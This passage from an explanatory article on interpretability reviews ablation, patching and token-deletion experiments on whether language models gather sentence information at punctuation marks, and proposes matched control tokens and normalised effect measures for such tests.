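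## Intervening on punctuation and choosing the control tokens

Even if a full stop holds more information about its sentence than any comparable word does, only an intervention on its hidden state can show whether the model uses that information. Much of the evidence for summary points comes from such interventions. Position also complicates these experiments, because changing a late token can have a large effect whatever the token is.

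### Ablation and patching

For ablation, Tigges and colleagues replace a hidden state with zeros or with an average over a dataset, or they remove only the part that lies along one direction. If $u$ is a vector of length one in that direction, setting this part to zero gives

$$h' = h - (u^{\top} h)\,u$$

For patching, the replacement state might come from a review of the same length with the opposite verdict. If the output then moves towards that verdict, the model was using something that differs between the two states.

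Ablation and patching can give different results. Suppose a full stop holds only the large constants that some models put at delimiters. Zeroing its state would damage the output because the model depends on those constants, but patching it would change nothing because they are the same for both reviews. With ablation alone, a token that holds no information about the review can therefore look like a summary of it.

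Both methods usually measure the effect by the *logit difference*, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.

### Why late tokens have an advantage

The model computes its answer only from the final state at the readout position, so zeroing any other token's state after the last layer has no effect on the answer. Zeroing the readout position's state at that point makes the output the same for every input. After the last layer, the readout position is therefore always necessary and sufficient for the answer, whether its token is a full stop, the word "and" or a line break.

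In earlier layers, other tokens can still affect the output, but only through attention in a later layer. Nearer tokens may have more effect, since Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that a word's influence on later states generally falls with distance.

The effect of ablating a token also depends on the layer. Suppose a model copies the verdict from "dull" to the tokens after it during layers 1 to 4. Ablating "dull" after layer 1 removes the verdict before most of the copying has happened, but ablating it after layer 5 does little harm because the copies survive. As "dull" loses influence across these layers, any token that receives a copy gains influence, including a full stop. We would therefore expect a full stop's influence to rise in the middle layers if it gathers information, but also if the model spreads information to every later token.

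### Removing sentiment at commas

Tigges and colleagues first looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents sentiment. Their main method learned a direction along which swapping part of the hidden state flipped the model's answer between positive and negative. They then tested the direction on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence film reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, classified correctly, so accuracy before any ablation was 100%.

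| What they ablated | Accuracy | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole state at commas, replaced with the average comma | 81% | 17% |
| Random directions at every token | over 99% | under 1% |

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and Geiger, 2024), the published version of the paper, gives the accuracy of random guessing as 50%. Ablating the direction everywhere therefore removes 38 of the 50 percentage points above chance (76%), while ablating it only at commas removes 18 (36%).

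Ablating the direction at commas has nearly half the effect of ablating it everywhere when measured by accuracy, but only about a quarter when measured by logit difference (18 out of 71). Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it gives a lot of weight to reviews that the model had barely classified correctly. Neither figure is the commas' true share of the total effect. If the model stores the verdict in several places, ablating one of them may have little effect, and ablating the rest may have nearly as much effect as ablating them all. Ablating the direction everywhere except at commas would test this.

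Replacing the whole state at the commas hurt performance about as much as removing only the sentiment direction, which suggests that sentiment is most of what the model uses from commas in this task. The suffix also ensures that the model's output is never read at a comma, which rules out the simplest form of the position objection, that commas matter only because the output is read there.

The random directions control for the choice of direction, but only leniently, because a random direction usually captures very little of a state with thousands of numbers. They do not control for the choice of token, and the paper's main text reports no ablation of the sentiment direction at an equal number of other words. A comma often follows the phrase that expresses an opinion, and so does the word after the comma. If ablating the sentiment direction at that word instead had reduced accuracy to 83%,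 we could conclude little about punctuation from the comma result, whereas a reduction to only 97% would be strong evidence that commas matter more than their neighbours.

### Patching phrases and their punctuation

In a second experiment, Tigges and colleagues used short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a grand gala, and the story ends with a phrase such as "John feels very". They measured the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous".

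They patched the value vectors that attention takes from each token, using a version of the story with the preferences reversed. They also froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't attend less to a patched comma. Patching the whole phrases, including their commas, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words reduced it by 38%, and patching only the two commas reduced it by 37%.

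The comma's effect is impressive, about as large as that of "hates" and "parties" together. Patching "John hates parties" can change only what the model takes from those two words, because "John" comes before "hates" or "loves" in the first sentence, so causal attention makes its states identical in both versions.

The word "and" could serve as a control, though the paper's main text does not use it. In the story template, "and" always comes directly after the comma ("parties, and"), so it has access to the same preference and is one token closer to the readout position. It also has little meaning of its own. Patching "and" would show whether the comma is special or the model spreads the preference over later tokens.

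### Lengthening the text after the phrase

Tigges and colleagues also varied the amount of irrelevant text after each preference, for example by following "John loves parties." with a description of John's red hat. They patched either the full stops that end the preferences or the words before them, then divided the first effect by the second.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops relative to words |
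|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

This is their best evidence against an explanation based on closeness to the readout position. The full stop is one token closer than the last word of the phrase, however long the story is. That one token is a smaller share of the total distance in a longer story, so it should not make the full stop's relative effect four times larger.

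For the first person in the story, causal attention prevents text added after the full stop from changing the full stop's states. The full stop's growing relative effect must therefore come from how later tokens use those states, not from what the states contain.

The ratio in the table may also rise because the words lose their effect while the full stops keep theirs, or because both lose influence at different rates. The absolute effects would distinguish these cases. The ratio also depends on the format, as it was 0.29 for full stops with no added text but 0.97 (37 divided by 38) for commas in the previous experiment.

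The added text supplies more possible controls, such as "He", which comes directly after the full stop in the paper's example. If the effect of "He" relative to the phrase stating the preference also grew with distance, the model would be relying more on later tokens in general. The experiment cannot rule this out because it compared full stops only with that phrase.

### Summary points that are not punctuation

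The first summary point that Tigges and colleagues describe is a noun, the second "movie" in prompts of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They traced how GPT-2 small completes these prompts and found that nine attention heads account for most of this behavior. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", and others read all three tokens to produce the answer.

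The prompt contains a comma, a full stop and a colon after the adjective, and any of them could have served as a summary point. But the heads' output mattered at only one intermediate token, the second "movie", which comes directly before the readout position, "is".

Similarly, in the stories about parties, heads that attend to the preferences tend to write to the second mention of the person's name and to "feels", the last two tokens before "very". Later heads then use those tokens for the answer.

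A noun, a name and a verb can therefore all serve as summary points, and all three come just before the readout position. The model may gather information close to where it will use it, or meaning may matter more than position, so that information about a film gathers at "movie" and information about John at "John". Adding a neutral clause, as in "This movie, which I saw on a Tuesday, is", would help to distinguish these explanations by moving the noun away from the readout position. Neither explanation requires punctuation to be special, although the commas in the stories show that punctuation can contribute.

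### Keeping only the punctuation in a logic task

Chauhan and Geiger found their summary points after fine-tuning GPT-2 small on RuleTaker, a dataset of simple logic problems whose answers are true, false or unknown. A typical problem is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary et al., 2026) extended the work to DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Without fine-tuning, the three models answered 27% to 45% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning raised this to 96% for GPT-2 and Gemma and 93% for DeepSeek.

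They then tested each layer in two ways. In the *necessity* test, they zeroed the states at the full stops and the question mark. In the *sufficiency* test, they kept those states and zeroed all the others. The second test is useful because other parts of a model can compensate for an ablation, which hides the importance of the removed states.

In GPT-2 (layers 0 to 11), punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five layers. Keeping only the punctuation preserved high accuracy in layers 7 to 11. In DeepSeek, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both necessary and sufficient in any layer.

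For GPT-2, they also tested the two marks separately. The question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in layers 7 to 11. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. The late-layer results are therefore evidence mainly about one token, the question mark at the end of the prompt.

The paper does not specify which token's state is used to produce the answer. It treats the task as classification with three labels, and according to the documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, the standard GPT-2 classifier uses the last token. If Chauhan and colleagues used that classifier and added nothing after the question, the answer was read from the question mark. The result for layer 11 then follows from the architecture and would be the same if every prompt ended in "please". The results for layers 7 to 10 would show that the last token's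 state contains the information needed for the answer by layer 7, which is evidence about when the model gathers information but not about punctuation.

DeepSeek's results do not quite fit this account. If one token's state after the last layer determines the answer, punctuation at that layer should be both necessary and sufficient when the token is a punctuation mark, and neither when it is a word. Chauhan and colleagues report that punctuation was sufficient but not necessary at the last layer. The layer they call the last may not be the model's final one, though, because the paper gives DeepSeek 24 layers in one place and 22 in another.

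Keeping only the full stops in layer 7 of GPT-2 also gave high accuracy, which is harder to explain. In the prompts as described, every full stop comes before the question, so its state cannot depend on the question. The sufficiency test also zeroed the question's words and the question mark, so the model had no way to distinguish "Is Harry round?" from "Is Harry tall?". Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the full stops to the question mark in this layer, but that would not restore the question. Perhaps many answers can be guessed from the facts and rules alone, or perhaps some prompts had a full stop after the question. Reporting the accuracy of a model that never receives the question would help to decide between these explanations.

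Zeroing nearly every token also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. In layer 4, accuracy was high when only the question mark remained, but low when every token except the full stops remained. When Chauhan and colleagues kept the question mark and one in fifteen, one in five, half or four in five of the other tokens, accuracy fell as they kept more. They propose that the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark. Even if that explanation is wrong, the drop means that high accuracy with nearly every token zeroed may be a poor guide to how the model normally works.

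These experiments include no control interventions on other tokens. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 preprint that they tested necessity and sufficiency only for punctuation.

### Swapping the first full stop

The same paper contains a better test of the summary-point claim. Chauhan and colleagues used a base prompt beginning "Dave is nice." and an override prompt beginning "Ben is purple." They replaced the state at the base prompt's first full stop with the one at the override prompt's first full stop, then asked "Is Ben purple?" and counted how often the model's answer fit the override prompt.

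In GPT-2, this share peaked in layer 4. In DeepSeek, it was just above 20% in the early layers, jumped to about 60% in layer 4 and fell back to 20%. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

The objection about the last token is much weaker here. The first full stop comes several sentences before the question, so its state can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it. The replacement is also a full stop's natural state instead of a vector of zeros, and both states come from full stops that follow one short sentence. If the model then answers that Ben is purple, that fact must have come from the full stop.

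Swapping all the words of the first sentence but not its full stop worked well in early layers and much less well in later ones. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this drop coincided with the peak for swapping the full stop. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the model transfers the sentence's information to its full stop during the first few layers.

The test lacks the same swap at a different token in the same position. The experimenters did swap the states at subjects and adjectives, but those tokens supply the fact themselves, so their influence in early layers is expected. A closer control would use "Dave is nice and Fiona is grey" and swap the state at "and", which has the same index as the full stop would have and is the same distance from the fact. If the model spreads facts to all later tokens, the effect of the swap at "and" should also peak in the middle layers. The fine-tuning data would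 need to include such sentences so that "and" in this position is not new to the model.

The paper comes close to such a control. Further runs used a newline or the token "END" instead of the full stop after the first sentence. "END" is not a punctuation mark, so an equally high peak there would suggest that any boundary marker has the same effect. The paper plots these curves layer by layer but gives no values and does not compare them with the curve for full stops. Even with that comparison, a mid-sentence word would still be needed to separate the effect of the boundary from that of position, because "END" also marks a boundary.

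The percentages also need a baseline, because with three possible answers some responses will match the override prompt by chance. Random guessing would match one time in three, which is more often than DeepSeek's 20% outside layer 4. Asking the same questions without a swap would show how much of the 20% is due to the swap. The jump to 60% at layer 4 would still need an explanation.

### Deleting punctuation from the prompt

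Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted tokens from the text instead of changing hidden states. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and BABILong-4k, which hides simple facts in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. In separate conditions, they removed all punctuation, all articles, or all stop words (common function words such as "the" and "and"). In another, they asked GPT-4o to remove only the stop words and punctuation that were unnecessary to the meaning.

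| Test and model | Original | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 38.6% | 34.7% | 37.7% |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 41.3% | 35.9% | 39.2% |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 40.3% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 35.6% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
| BABILong, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0% | 37.7% | 38.6% | 33.4% | 38.7% |
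| BABILong, Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 36.8% | 32.4% | 31.2% |
| BABILong, Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 35.9% | 38.9% | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6% | 33.3% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 30.8% |

Removing punctuation lowered MMLU scores by 1.1 percentage points on average, the same as removing articles. On BABILong, it lowered scores by 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 for articles. Punctuation therefore seems to matter more in long texts, as expected under the summary-point hypothesis. But BABILong also requires finding where a hidden fact ends and the text from the book resumes, and full stops mark those places. Liu and Ding's results suggest that these markers alone could help substantially.

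Deleting punctuation has several other side effects. Each deleted mark moves all later tokens one position earlier, so a text that loses 400 marks ends 400 positions earlier. The facts also move closer to the question, which might help the model and hide some of the harm from removing the punctuation. The text becomes unlike most of the model's training data. In a science question, a rule that deletes every full stop could turn 0.5 into 05.

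The GPT-4o condition was meant to show that even harmless deletions reduce accuracy. On BABILong, however, Mistral and Qwen scored lower in this condition than when every stop word and punctuation mark was removed (31.2% against 31.4% for Mistral, and 30.8% against 32.2% for Qwen). If accuracy falls because the information stored at the deleted tokens is lost, deleting fewer tokens should not lower it more. Irregular deletions may lower accuracy more than consistent ones, or the differences may be noise, since the paper gives no margins of error.

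The missing condition deletes an equal number of other tokens. Random content words would be a poor choice, as they were in Dangal and Shakya's experiments, because they carry more meaning than punctuation. Deleting equal numbers of commas, articles and prepositions would be fairer. Better still, the researcher can leave the text unchanged and ablate the hidden states, so that every token keeps its position.

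### A study that tested several tokens

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) set a good example for choosing controls in *Copying Before Suppression*, although they did not study punctuation. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models give a higher probability to "John", the name that occurs twice. To find out why, Dahiya and Blondin intervened at the second mention of the repeated name and at three other tokens: its first mention, the name that occurs once, and the token directly after the first mention.

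The intervention replaced the hidden state at each token with a random vector of the same length, in layers 3 to 5 of the smallest model. The table gives the change in the logit difference, where a positive difference favours the correct name. Before the intervention, the difference was −0.753 early in training and +3.790 at the end.

| Token | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.920 | −4.126 |
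| First mention of the repeated name | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Token after the first mention | −0.815 | −4.450 |
| Name that occurs once | −3.536 | −9.063 |

In the fully trained model, replacing the second mention eliminated the preference for the correct name. Replacing the control token, which has no obvious role in the task, lowered that preference slightly more, so the size of the effect does not prove that the second mention has a special role. Dahiya and Blondin instead base their conclusion on the change of sign between the two stages of training, which occurred only at the second mention.

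They also replaced the second mention's state with the state from a sentence that had a different name in its place. At the end of training, the change was −4.123, almost the same as with a random vector. They infer that the effect comes from disrupting the original state rather than from importing a particular name. A study of punctuation could make the same comparison by patching in a full stop's state from a favourable review. If the effect matches that of a random vector, the favourable verdict did not cause the change in output.

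Their control token comes right after the first mention and several tokens before the second, so it is not matched with the second mention for distance to the readout position. This matters little for their question, since they compare each token with itself at another stage of training, but it would matter a great deal in a test of punctuation.

### Controls for a test of punctuation

A patching experiment can start from the same kind of minimal pair as a probing experiment, such as "The film was dull. It ran for two hours on a Tuesday. Verdict:" and "The film was dull and it ran for two hours on a Tuesday. Verdict:". If each word is one token, the first full stop and "and" have the same index, the same lag from "dull" and the same distance to the readout position. The researcher patches each one from the matching token in a version that says "good" instead of "dull".

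The two versions may differ in how confident the model is to begin with, so it is better to report the share of the possible change than the change itself:

$$E = \frac{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{reversed}}}$$

Here $D$ is the logit difference, measured in the original text, after the patch, and in the text with the opposite verdict. Suppose the version with the full stop has an original difference of 3.0, a reversed one of −3.0 and a patched one of 1.2, while the version with "and" has 2.0, −2.0 and 1.0. Patching the full stop changes the logit difference by 1.8 and patching "and" changes it by only 1.0, but as shares of the gap between the original and reversed values, these changes are 0.30 and 0.25. Most of the full stop's apparent advantage came from the model's greater confidence in the first version.

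The researcher should also patch the tokens on either side of the full stop. Patching "Dull" shows how much the model still takes from the word itself at that layer, and patching "It" shows whether the model carries the verdict on to the next token. If patching "It" or the full stop alone gives a share of 0.30 and patching both together gives 0.32, the model probably has the same information in both places and can use either. If patching both gives 0.60, the two tokens make separate contributions.

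Natural text needs a different approach, because not every comma has a counterpart. The researcher should compare the effect of ablating all the commas in a review with the effect of ablating an equal number of other tokens, chosen at similar distances from the readout position and at similar lags from the words that express the verdict. Function words make better controls than content words, since ablating a word like "dull" removes the verdict itself. Repeating the selection many times gives a range of control effects for the comparison, which is better than relying on a single selection that might happen to contain unimportant words.

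The intervention also has to be equally strong at every token. Zeroing moves a state by its full length. Replacing it with a random vector of the same length moves it about 1.4 times as far, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Replacing a comma with the average comma may move it much less, since commas resemble one another, while replacing "film" with the average of all nouns may move it further. Averaging over each word separately makes the comparison fairer, and reporting the distance moved would reveal any remaining imbalance. Full stops with massive activations still need separate treatment, because most of their length comes from constant values.

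Adding neutral text after a punctuation mark prevents the mark from being the readout position. For questions like those in RuleTaker, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on prompts that end with the question mark, another on prompts that add "Answer" after it, and a third on prompts that put the question first, as in "Is Harry round? Harry is tall. Tall people are round." If the results for layers 7 to 11 come from the readout position, the necessary and sufficient token in those layers should be the question mark in the first copy, "Answer" in the second and the final full stop in the third. If the question mark itself matters, it should keep much of its importance when it is no longer last.
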